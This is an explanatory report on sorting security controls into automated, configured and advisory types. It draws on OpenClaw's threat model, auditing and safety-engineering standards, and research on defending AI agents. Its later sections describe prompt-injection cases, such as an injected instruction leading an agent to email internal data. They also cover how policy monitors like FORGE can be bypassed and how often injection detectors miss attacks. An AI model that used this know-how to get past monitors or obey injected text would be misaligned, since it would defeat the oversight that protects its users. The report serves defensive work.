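# Automated, configured and advisory security controls, and how far each can be relied on

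## What are automated, configured and advisory controls, and how can one tell them apart?

A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat. A threat is any event or action, accidental or deliberate, that could breach a system's security and cause harm. Door locks, passwords, firewalls, backups and staff training are controls. Practitioners also call controls "mitigations".

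People responsible for a system commonly set out their controls in a security plan. They first list the threats, then choose controls for each one and record what state those controls are in. This second step is called mitigation planning, and it is the seventh phase in Agentic Threat Modeling's *Mitigation Catalog*, a public list of controls for AI systems. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called residual risk.

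Controls listed in the same column of such a plan may work by themselves, work only if somebody has set them correctly, or be advice that does nothing until a person follows it. If the plan does not mark which is which, readers cannot judge from it how much risk remains.

### AI agents and OpenClaw

Many of the examples involve AI agents, because their makers use all three types of control heavily. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, sending mail or changing files. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* lists planning, memory and tool use among the things that separate an agent from a model that only predicts text. To act, the model issues a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to carry out an action. That software can grant the request, refuse it or hold it until a person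 answers.

Many harmless programs run shell commands. Agents are a problem, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, because a model reading untrusted input determines what goes into the command. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a message, page or file that the model takes as an instruction, although its user never gave it. A common way to limit the damage is a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.

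OpenClaw is an open-source assistant agent that people install on their own machines and talk to through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It can run shell commands, read and write files and send messages. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, stresses that OpenClaw does this without continuous human oversight.

In OpenClaw, the gateway is the program that routes messages to the agent and checks who is connecting. A skill is a downloadable extension, and ClawHub is the marketplace for skills. The operator is the person or organisation that installs and sets up the agent, as distinct from the vendor who makes it. The OpenClaw project warns operators that prompt injection remains a danger even when only the owner can message the assistant, because a web page, an email or an attachment can carry the hostile text.

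One row from OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework*, a threat model for the software, shows the problem with plans that don't distinguish between types of control. The threat is attackers scanning the internet for exposed gateways. The current mitigations are "Tailscale auth option, bind to loopback by default". Tailscale is a private networking service, and a gateway bound to loopback accepts connections only from its own machine. The residual risk is "Medium", and the recommendations include better documentation of secure deployment. An operator may never turn on the Tailscale option, may have changed the loopback default, and may not read any improved documentation. The row gives the same "Medium" rating whether all of these controls work on a machine or none do.

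### Three types, by what must be true when the attack comes

The types differ in what has to be true at the moment of an attack for the control to do its job.

An **automated control** is one that software or hardware applies every time, without anyone having to switch it on, configure it or obey it. For example, ClawHub cleans the file paths in every uploaded skill so that the skill cannot write outside its own folder.

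A **configured control** works only if its code runs and someone has enabled it, set it correctly and kept it that way. OpenClaw's sandbox is a configured control because the software includes it but an operator has to turn it on. Settings that were correct at installation may gradually depart from the intended ones, which is called configuration drift.

An **advisory control** is guidance that reduces risk only if somebody reads it and follows it when it applies.

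No standard appears to define these three types under these names, so this report uses them as working terms. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "automated" in its report IR 8011 to describe a way of assessing controls, in which a program compares a system's actual state with the desired one and reports the difference. The control being assessed may be of any type. Auditors, safety engineers and government bodies have older schemes that make a similar distinction.

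A control's type does not determine its strength. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates each control on the ClawHub marketplace. The marketplace's code rejects every upload from a GitHub account less than 14 days old, and the project rates this rule "Medium", because an attacker can wait two weeks. It rates virus scanning "High when enabled". Scanning is the stronger control, but it is less certain to be in effect, since it works only where an operator has supplied the key for the scanning service. Estimating residual risk therefore requires knowing both how much a control achieves when it works and what it depends on to work.

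### Three questions that sort them

Three questions are usually enough to place a control.

1. Does it hold if nobody does anything?
2. Does it hold if a setting is wrong?
3. Who must act?

For an automated control, the answer to the first two questions is yes, and the answer to the third is nobody. For a configured control, the answer to the second question is no, and the answer to the first depends on the default, which is the value a setting has if nobody changes it. The person who must act is whoever manages the settings. They act in advance, and the software responds when an attack comes. For an advisory control, the answer to the first question is no, and the person who must act is the reader of the advice, often every time the situation recurs.

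A missing setting and a wrong one can have opposite effects. If an operator configures no valid way of authenticating callers, the OpenClaw gateway refuses connections, which engineers call failing closed. But if the operator sets the authentication mode to "none", which the project's own audit checks for, some of the gateway's interfaces accept requests from anyone who can reach them. Authentication is therefore a configured control, even though leaving it unconfigured is safe.

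Settings can also look right but have no effect. OpenClaw's audit warns when an operator has configured a Docker sandbox (Docker is a widely used tool for isolating programs) but left sandbox mode off. A reviewer who saw the Docker settings in the file might well conclude that the sandbox was on. The second question therefore has to cover every setting the control depends on, including the one that turns it on.

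The answers also depend on one's role. Virus scanning on ClawHub is a configured control for the people who run the marketplace, but somebody who downloads a skill has no control over whether it was scanned. A plan should answer the questions for the operator whose system it covers and note which controls depend on somebody else's settings.

Some features combine several controls under one name. OpenClaw's "pairing" is the usual way to keep strangers from messaging the agent. An unknown sender receives a code, and the agent ignores the sender's message until the owner approves. The code's expiry after an hour is automated. The use of pairing is configured, because it applies only while the messaging policy is set to "pairing", and an operator can change the policy to "open". Recognising the sender before approving is advisory, because it relies only on the owner's good sense and whatever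 guidance the project offers. These three controls belong on separate lines in a plan.

### Reading the verbs of a plan

Most plans do not label their controls by type, but their verbs give a first indication. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), an analysis that the Cloud Security Alliance published in February, describes mitigations for each of 39 threats to OpenClaw. Its wording suggests an automated control when validation "rejects" a configuration file that every user of the machine can read, a configured control when logs "can be configured" to redact sensitive text, and an advisory control when users "should only install" skills from trusted sources.

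The third sentence passes the test without trouble. Nothing in it would stop a user from installing a malicious skill, and the user must act. (Huang lists a scanner for skills as well, which is a separate control.)

The sentence about logs is correct but incomplete, because elsewhere in the same analysis Huang writes that redaction "is enabled by default". Both statements can be true, and the type stays the same because a wrong setting still defeats the control. But the answer to the first question changes. Someone who read only the first entry would think an operator has to switch redaction on, when the operator actually has to leave it on.

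"Rejects" is the least accurate verb, because it implies that the software will not run with an unsafe file. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists a world-readable configuration file as a "critical" finding with an optional automatic repair, and the project's security page describes a diagnostic command that can warn about the permissions and offer to tighten them. In both cases somebody has to run a command. According to OpenClaw's configuration guide, the gateway does refuse to start if the file contains unknown keys, malformed types or invalid values. That is an automated control, but it checks what is in the file, not who can read it.

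Huang may have read a different version of the code from the one that these pages describe, but a later flaw also counts against his verb. OSV's *CVE-2026-53856* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that OpenClaw version 2026.4.23 restored a configuration file with permissions so broad that other users of a shared machine could read it. A program that reliably rejected such files would have rejected the one it had just restored. The verb is a hypothesis about the software, and it is easy to test by loosening the file's permissions on a spare machine and checking whether the program starts.

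Several other wordings in the analysis should be read with the same suspicion. The most common is "flags", which Huang uses to describe the security audit in 17 of his 39 entries. The audit is a command that OpenClaw's developers advise operators to run regularly, so it flags nothing until someone runs it, although the word suggests that it works unprompted. Someone must then read the findings and fix the problems. The command has a repair option, but the developers deliberately keep it narrow. It tightens file permissions, restores log redaction and closes certain open group policies, while most findings in the catalogue have no automatic fix. Where the audit only flags a problem, it is therefore advisory in effect, even though it is software.

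A small qualifier can also change a control's type. In one entry, Huang writes that elevated commands, which run with extra privileges, "require explicit approval"; in another, that they require it "where configured". The second wording makes approval a configured control, but someone who read only the first entry would have classified it as automated.

"Should" covers more than advice to users. Huang's advice that users "should configure log retention policies" recommends a setting, so the plan should list it as a configured control that nobody has set yet. His statement that skill signing "should be implemented for production deployments" is a proposal, because users can't turn on a feature that hasn't been built. The plan should list skill signing as work to be done, and it reduces no risk until it is built.

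### How the types cross the usual division

Security textbooks usually divide controls by purpose and by when they act. Agentic Threat Modeling defines preventive controls as those that stop a threat from occurring, before the attack; detective controls as those that identify a threat during or after the attack; corrective controls as those that help a system recover afterwards; and deterrent controls as those that work psychologically, before the attack, by discouraging the attacker from trying.

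This division does not show whether a control needs anyone to do anything. The catalogue's preventive controls for the model itself include restrictions on who can reach the model's interfaces and a carefully structured system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should behave. Both count as preventive because they aim to stop an attack before it happens. But access restrictions hold whatever the model does, provided that someone has set them properly, while the system prompt holds only if the model follows it.

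A control for any of these purposes can be automated, configured or advisory. The following table gives examples from the catalogue, Huang and OpenClaw's documentation.

| | Automated | Configured | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventive** | Gateway refuses to start on invalid settings | Sandbox, once the operator turns it on | Users install only skills they trust |
| **Detective** | Software logs every tool call | Virus scan of skills, once an operator supplies the key | Operator runs the audit and reads the findings |
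| **Corrective** | System replaces credentials when it suspects a compromise | Spending limit halts a runaway agent | Staff follow a written recovery procedure |
| **Deterrent** | Interface tells users that it logs their inputs | Audit logs go to a separate account, once someone enables them | Managers remind staff of fines and legal action |

Where some entries belong depends on how a team builds them. Automatic credential replacement, for example, moves from automated to configured if it has an off switch or a threshold that somebody must set.

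### Mixed cases

A protective default that an operator can switch off looks automated on a fresh installation but is closer to a configured control. Loopback binding, pairing and log redaction in OpenClaw are examples. They work if nobody changes them, which makes them much better than options that start switched off, but a wrong setting disables them. A plan should therefore record the value on the actual machine rather than the documented default, partly because documents disagree. OpenClaw's threat model labels the Docker sandbox "default", while its security page calls sandboxing "opt-in". Huang describes the isolation of one sender's conversation from another's as default behaviour, but in the project's documentation the default is a single shared session for all direct messages. The command-line set-up does, however, write the isolating value if no value is set.

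Who can change a setting also matters. OpenClaw lets the agent alter parts of its own configuration, but the tool for doing this blocks changes to the settings that govern command approval. An attacker who controls the model therefore cannot use that tool to turn approvals off. The operator can still turn them off, so approval remains a configured control, even though an automated one limits what the agent can change through the tool.

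An approval prompt pauses an agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. In OpenClaw, these prompts are off by default for commands on the host machine, so someone has to configure them first. The developers describe this default as intentional for a single trusted user. Once the prompts are on, the code reliably enforces the pause. But the protection depends on the person's answers, and someone who allows everything has none. Approval prompts therefore lean towards advisory, and how well people answer them is an empirical question.

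A model instruction is a rule written in plain language for the AI model, such as a system prompt or a file of project rules. It leans towards advisory because the model may not comply with it, though it can look automated because the software delivers the text to the model every time. The OpenClaw developers call system-prompt guardrails "soft guidance only" and assign hard enforcement to tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders, all of which they say operators can disable. A model instruction is unusual among advisory controls in that a model has to comply with it, and a prompt injection reaches that model through the same channel as the rule.

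## How have auditing, safety engineering and government standards drawn the same line?

Long before language models were connected to shells, other professions had to decide how far they could rely on measures that need a person. Financial auditors separate automated from manual controls. NIST marks who carries out each control in its security catalogue. Occupational safety specialists rank protections by how little they require of workers, and process safety engineers estimate how often each kind of safeguard fails.

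### Automated and manual controls in auditing

An auditor has to judge whether a company's own checks would catch a wrong figure in its accounts. One common check compares a purchase order, the supplier's shipping document and the supplier's invoice. Auditors call this an automated control if accounting software makes the comparison, and a manual control if a clerk does.

ISA 315, the international standard on assessing the risk of misstated accounts, cautiously favours automated controls over manual ones. AUASB's *Considerations for Understanding Information Technology (IT)* (2020), an appendix to the Australian version, says automated controls "may be more reliable" because people cannot bypass, ignore or override them as easily, and because they are less prone to simple mistakes. The advantage is greatest where transactions are numerous and repetitive, errors are predictable, and a designer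 can specify exactly how the check should work.

An older edition of ISA 315, published by Chartered Accountants Ireland, lists situations that suit manual controls: large or unusual transactions, errors that are hard to define or predict, changing circumstances that an existing automated control does not cover, and the monitoring of automated controls. Some of an agent's work also suits manual controls. Software can easily check whether a command is on a permitted list, but it is much harder to specify in advance whether a particular email is sensible to send.

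US auditors can save work because of this difference. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), issued by the regulator that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, describes entirely automated application controls as "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". It therefore allows a method called benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once, which sets a baseline. In later years the auditor may skip that test, provided that two conditions hold:

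1. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
2. The auditor verifies that the control itself has not changed since the baseline, for example from a reliable report of when the company's live programs were compiled.

Manual controls need more repeated testing than automated ones. Under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, an auditor who plans to rely on a manual control should test how consistently people apply it.

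The first condition concerns what auditors call general IT controls. The Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020), which reproduces the international text of ISA 315, defines these as controls over IT processes that support the continued proper operation of the whole computing environment. AUASB's *Considerations for Understanding General IT Controls* (2020) gives examples such as testing and approving program changes before they go live, restricting who can install them, and limiting administrator accounts, because an operating system administrator can override other controls. Without such measures, somebody could rewrite the invoice check the day after the auditor tested it, and the test result would not apply to the new version.

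The same condition applies to AI agents. A sandbox is little use against an agent that can edit the sandbox's settings. OpenClaw blocks the agent from changing its own approval settings, which auditors would call a control over changes to another control.

A control can stop working even if its code doesn't change. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest correctly only while its table of rates is correct. Another example is a check designed for a file of only positive amounts, which stops being effective once credits appear in the file. Auditors therefore have to set a new baseline from time to time. An agent's list of permitted web addresses is like the table of rates, and an agent gaining a new tool is like credits appearing in the file.

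Auditors have no separate category for configured controls. AUASB counts "configurable settings" as automated controls, alongside algorithms, calculations and data extraction. But it also treats settings as a source of risk, and notes that customers can configure many software packages without modifying the source code. This complicates PCAOB's observation that benchmarking can work especially well for purchased software when the vendor gives customers no access to the code. Those customers may still be able to change a control's settings, for example by raising the permitted difference between an order and an invoice from 2% to 200%.

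Some auditors of business software do distinguish "inherent controls" from "configurable controls". Mastering SAP (2023), a set of conference slides on auditing SAP's widely used accounting and purchasing software, lists the two separately. The slides also name valuable settings that are off by default and that implementation teams often miss, including dual control over sensitive fields and tolerances for budgets and inventory adjustments. The slides show that practitioners have found a reason to look at settings separately, but conference slides are weak authority for a definition, and ISA 315 does not use these terms in its list of automated controls.

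Auditing also separates badly designed controls from those that are not working. Under the PCAOB's definitions, a control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when it operated as designed. A well-designed control has a deficiency in operation if it does not operate as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. In these terms, ClawHub's account-age rule is weak in design, and virus scanning without its key is deficient in operation.

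The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, written by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts implementation between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. To assess implementation, auditors ask whether the control exists and is in operation. To judge whether it operates effectively, they consider whether it was applied at the relevant times, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means". A plan that records "Docker sandbox" is evidence only of design until someone checks that sandbox mode is on.

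The PCAOB's rules on evidence are equally useful to a security team. They rank four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never sufficient, and an auditor may not infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. A year without a known breach is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is effective, and an administrator's assurance that it is on is only slightly better. Trying to reach a forbidden file from inside the sandbox provides much better evidence.

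### Who implements a control in NIST SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53 Revision 5, is a catalogue from which US federal agencies select their controls. The "implemented by" column in the Appendix C tables marks a control "S" if a system typically implements it by technical means, "O" if the organisation typically does so through people and nontechnical means, and "O/S" if it is typically implemented by a combination of the two.

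| Marking | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| S | AC-7, unsuccessful logon attempts | The system limits consecutive failed logins and responds when a user exceeds the limit |
| O | AT-2, literacy training and awareness | The organisation trains its users in security and privacy |
| O/S | SI-3, malicious code protection | Software scans for malicious code, while staff configure it and deal with false alarms |

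Of the four schemes, this one is closest to what a security plan needs, because it labels each control and fits in one column. But the label records who does the work, which is not quite the same as what the control depends on.

In AC-7, NIST lets the organisation set the number of failed login attempts allowed, the period over which the system counts them, and the response. The control would carry an "S" whether the limit was five attempts or five thousand, although a limit of five thousand would do little to stop someone guessing a weak password. The "S" marking therefore covers both automated and configured controls.

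NIST's "O", for organisational controls, is also broader than "advisory". An employer can make personnel screening compulsory by withholding access until it is complete, but security training cannot compel an employee to handle a suspicious attachment safely six months later. A plan that copied NIST's column would still have to record which organisational measures somebody enforces.

NIST describes the markings as notional because organisations can implement a control differently. The markings are a starting point for a plan, but the operator still has to check the actual system.

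### The hierarchy of hazard controls

Occupational safety asks which protection to try first. The US workplace-safety research institute, NIOSH, sets out five levels in its *Hierarchy of Controls*. For a noisy machine in a factory, they might be:

1. **Elimination:** stop doing the work that needs the machine.
2. **Substitution:** replace it with a quieter one.
3. **Engineering controls:** put a soundproof enclosure around it.
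4. **Administrative controls:** limit the time that each worker spends near it.
5. **Personal protective equipment:** give workers earplugs.

NIOSH bases the order on general effectiveness and notes that administrative controls and protective equipment require significant effort from workers and their supervisors. Enclosing a noisy machine reduces the noise for everyone in the room, including visitors who have never read the safety rules, while earplugs protect only the people who wear them and fit them properly every shift. Earplugs leave the machine as loud as before, so any lapse exposes the worker to the full noise.

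Earplugs rank below a written rota, which shows that a control is not dependable just because it is physical. The same is true of controls in software, as OpenClaw's security audit illustrates.

NIOSH also says that the best engineering controls are part of the original equipment, need little input from users, and prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. These features roughly distinguish an automated control from a configured one. An enclosure with a door that workers prop open on hot days is more like a configured control, because its protection depends on whether they keep the door shut.

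The two highest levels change the hazard itself, which the three control types do not. An operator whose agent only reads a calendar can leave out the tool for running shell commands, so there are no shell commands to sandbox or approve. Replacing a general-purpose tool with one that can only read calendar entries would be substitution. But if the operator removes the shell tool through a setting, another change to that setting can bring it back.

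The hierarchy permits lower-level controls. US regulations, for example, require employers to use engineering controls as far as feasible, but allow respirators where such controls are not feasible or while employers are installing them. Developers can likewise use a warning to users while they build a proper restriction. The hierarchy only ranks controls, so it does not indicate how much protection is lost in the meantime.

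### Failure on demand in process safety

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants do attach numbers. They divide safeguards into three groups according to how they act:

- A **passive** safeguard works without anything having to move or respond. A containment wall around a storage tank is an example.
- An **active** safeguard has to detect a condition and act on it. A relief valve opens when pressure rises too far. A safety-instrumented system uses sensors, a controller and usually a valve to shut down a process before it becomes dangerous.
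- A **procedural** safeguard needs a person, such as an operator who closes a valve when an alarm sounds.

Passive safeguards resemble automated controls, and procedural safeguards resemble advisory controls. No category matches configured controls, although many active safeguards depend on settings. For example, a relief valve set to open at the wrong pressure may be in working order and still fail to protect the tank.

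The usual measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. A value of 0.01 means one failure in 100 demands. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, gives typical values in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a guide to a method that multiplies these probabilities for independent safeguards. The international standard IEC 61511 defines bands of this probability, called safety integrity levels, for safety-instrumented systems.

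| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Containment wall | About 0.01 | Proper design, construction and maintenance |
| Safety-instrumented system, level 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Demands no more than once a year; regular testing |
| Safety-instrumented system, level 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | The same |
| Safety-instrumented system, level 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | The same |
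| Person responding to an alarm | About 0.1 | Ten minutes to respond; a clear, reliable signal; a simple, documented action |

On these figures, a level 2 system fails 10 to 100 times less often than a person answering an alarm. The person's figure is also favourable. For a response within ten minutes, the guide reports published values from 0.1 to 1, where 1 means that the person always fails.

The figures for safety-instrumented systems depend on people too, because somebody has to test the equipment. A valve that has seized looks the same as a working one until someone tries to close it. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T, a failure remains undiscovered for half an interval on average. For a simple system with a low failure rate, this gives

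average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

Suppose a system has 0.01 hidden failures a year. If it is tested every year, its average probability of failure is 0.005, which is in the level 2 band. If the same system is tested every five years, the average is 0.025, which is in the level 1 band. Auditors reached a similar position when they decided to rely on an automated control only if the environment around it continues to be checked.

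### Why the numbers do not carry over to attackers

A probability of failure on demand assumes that the demand does not depend on the state of the safeguard. A tank is no more likely to need its shut-off valve when the valve has seized, but an attacker can look for a safeguard that has failed and strike there. Suppose that 1% of an agent's gateways have authentication switched off. Someone who picked a gateway at random would have a 1% chance of finding it open. An attacker who scans the whole internet can find nearly all of the open ones, so the 1% figure does not measure the risk to their operators.

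Attackers can also try again. If a control stops nine out of ten attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Software often makes this worse because its failures are not independent. An input that gets past a filter once will usually do so every time, on every machine running the same version.

Attackers may target the safeguard itself. In 2017, attackers reached the safety-instrumented system of an industrial plant and tried to reprogram it with malware that the security company FireEye named Triton. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. The controllers had a physical key switch meant to prevent reprogramming during normal operation, but their manufacturer, Schneider Electric, reported that the plant had left the switch in the "program" position. The automated control was protected by a configured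 one that was set wrongly, and failure rates for valves and sensors would not have predicted this.

Auditing deals with deliberate wrongdoing more directly than process safety does. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to fail to prevent or detect fraud than error, and that collusion or management override can circumvent them. The same control can therefore deserve different ratings for accidents and for deliberate attempts to defeat it.

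The ordering is more likely to hold up than the numbers, because it is based on what each control depends on, and attackers can exploit those dependences. They can deceive a person who has to follow advice, or look for a setting that somebody got wrong. A control that relies on neither advice nor settings prevents both attacks, though its code may still contain a flaw.

The comparison is fair only between controls that would be about equally effective if they worked as intended. A careful reviewer may notice a new kind of attack that an automated filter was not designed to catch, and the older ISA 315 favours manual controls in cases like this. A single flaw in widely used software also exposes every installation at once, whereas different people make different mistakes.

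The conditions attached to the published figures are another reason not to copy them into a security plan. The figure of 0.1 assumes that a person receives a clear signal and has a simple, documented response to it. An approval prompt also asks a person to respond to a signal, but somebody supervising an agent may face dozens of prompts a day with no written procedure for answering them, and an attacker may have written the command that the prompt displays.

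## How reliable is an automated control, and what makes one fail?

An automated control depends on its design, not on a careful operator or an attentive user. It has to be in the path of the attack, resist interference and apply the right rule. Computer scientists set out most of these conditions in the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely.

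### The conditions for trustworthy enforcement

The Air Force's main worry was a legitimate user who wrote a program to get at other people's data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

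1. **It is tamper-proof.** Otherwise a hostile program could rewrite the check.
2. **The system always invokes it.** If the system suspends the check for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions.
3. **It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system from Honeywell. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would still not have met the conditions, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several authorised attempts to break into GCOS III had succeeded.

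*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) draws eight design principles from experience. One of these, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Remembered approvals are therefore suspect, because a permission may have changed since the system last checked it.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. Suppose an agent may fetch only the web addresses on a permitted list, and somebody forgets one that it needs. A task fails, the user complains and somebody corrects the list. If the agent may instead fetch anything except the addresses on a blocked list, a forgotten address doesn't interrupt its work, so nobody complains and the gap can go unnoticed until an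 attacker uses it.

Testing cannot fully make up for a weak design. Anderson observed that authorised attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. Likewise, a sandbox that blocks access to one forbidden file may still leave open a route that nobody tried.

### One tool call, step by step

FORGE, a monitor for AI agents, applies the same ideas to tool calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which is designed to treat the model as untrusted and enforce rules in the software around it. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outsider, and the model follows it.

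1. The agent reads the supplier's document, and FORGE records the text as untrusted input.
2. The agent reads an internal file, and FORGE records its contents as sensitive.
3. The model issues a tool call to email an outside address. Code that FORGE has inserted into the agent's software suspends the call.
4. The monitor collects the relevant facts: the action and its details, the identity of the user behind it, and the earlier events that may have influenced it.
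5. A rule engine evaluates the policy against these facts.
6. A rule denies the email, so the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. If the policy had allowed the email, the monitor would have released the call to the mail service.

The rule that applies at step 5 has three conditions:

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

Here a is the action that the agent wants to take. The label "tainted" spreads from one event to the next:

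Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e), or if e depends on an event e′ and Tainted(e′)

The label for secrets spreads in the same way, so the email counts as tainted even if the model read the document ten steps earlier and paraphrased it. A check that looked only at the tool call could not distinguish this email from a harmless one whose contents came from a public document.

Each condition for trustworthy enforcement could be missing somewhere along this path.

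| Condition | How it could be missing |
|---|---|
| Always invoked | At step 3, the agent's code opens a network connection directly, without the tools and web libraries that FORGE monitors |
| Accurate facts | At step 4, the record lacks the link between the document and the email, so the email does not count as tainted |
| Tamper-proof | The policy lets the agent run commands that change the policy or the monitor |
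| Small enough to verify | The rules are short, but the code that intercepts calls and records events is too large to check completely |
| Fail-safe default | At step 6, no rule covers the action, and the operator has chosen to allow such actions |

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will not run, whatever the model does, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts are accurate.

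Someone also has to write the policy rules. FORGE is therefore a configured control for an operator who supplies them, but it could be an automated control for customers whose vendor builds it into a product with fixed rules. Its test results show how well enforcement works once the rules are in place.

### What enforcement achieves and what it costs

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They ran each configuration five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In all the results below, the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, a simple defence included in the benchmark.

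| Additional protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Filter that limits the agent to tools relevant to the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules on where each action came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, stricter rules on information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The stricter rules block any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The other set checks whether the user requested the action and whether its details came from an acceptable source, so it allows more legitimate work. Even so, the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks under this set than it would have without it.

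FORGE had blocked some of the remaining attacks that were counted as successes. Without them, the success rate under the less strict rules falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that did succeed all involved the agent's final written answer, which did not pass through the monitor.

Enforcement does not always reduce task completion. On an airline customer service benchmark, enforcement by FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked at least one action, which suggests that the agents used its explanations to correct their mistakes.

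CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, intervenes earlier. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. A second model processes the untrusted data but has no tools. An injected instruction therefore cannot add a step to the program, though it may distort a summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check rules on data flow before each tool call.

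*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures arose because the plan had to be fixed before any data had been seen. The tests included no rules on data flow, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

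Benchmarks like AgentDojo measure the model's resistance and the control's together, since an attack also fails if the model ignores it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) removes the model's contribution by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker had complete control of the model. This test is more relevant to an automated control, which should hold whatever the model does. The paper's enforcement layer let no data leak in the four AgentDojo domains, but 18 other attacks succeeded.

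### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A path check, a size limit and a blocked address are deterministic controls. Each applies an exact rule, so a person who reads the rule can work out the result for any input. FORGE's policy rules are also deterministic, unless their author builds a classifier into them.

Malware scanners and prompt-injection detectors are usually probabilistic controls. They estimate whether something is harmful from its resemblance to known examples or from suspicious features. They generally give the same text the same score each time, so "probabilistic" refers to their error rate. Nobody can list in advance which inputs they will get wrong.

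A size limit and a detector that scores text both run without human help, so both can be automated controls. But a detector makes errors, and an attacker can search for them. Many detectors are free to download, so an attacker can privately reword a text until its score drops, whereas rewording does not help against a size limit.

### How often detectors miss

A detector gives each text a score, and the user sets the threshold score at which it blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless text. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

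*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports two extreme cases. A detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs but missed 92% of indirect injections, which are attacks that arrive in outside content. Another, from Deepset, missed only 0.2% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. The researchers also had a general-purpose language model judge the inputs, using four versions of the question. Depending on the wording, its miss rate for indirect injections ranged from 89% to 7%, and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

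*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen detectors on the text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, to collect harmless outputs. He then planted known attacks in the data and replayed the calls. He also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with injected instructions. The table gives miss rates for five of the detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs.

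| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| Prismor (2026) | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |

PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but among the worst on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs's training data contained nothing from the three benchmarks, but it did include text in the form that agents receive. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training data in form, and that benchmark scores mostly measure this resemblance.

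A vendor's published score is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate for a particular agent. Even Liu's figures are probably too favourable, because he used fixed attacks not designed to evade a specific detector, and chose each threshold using the same harmless texts he used for the test.

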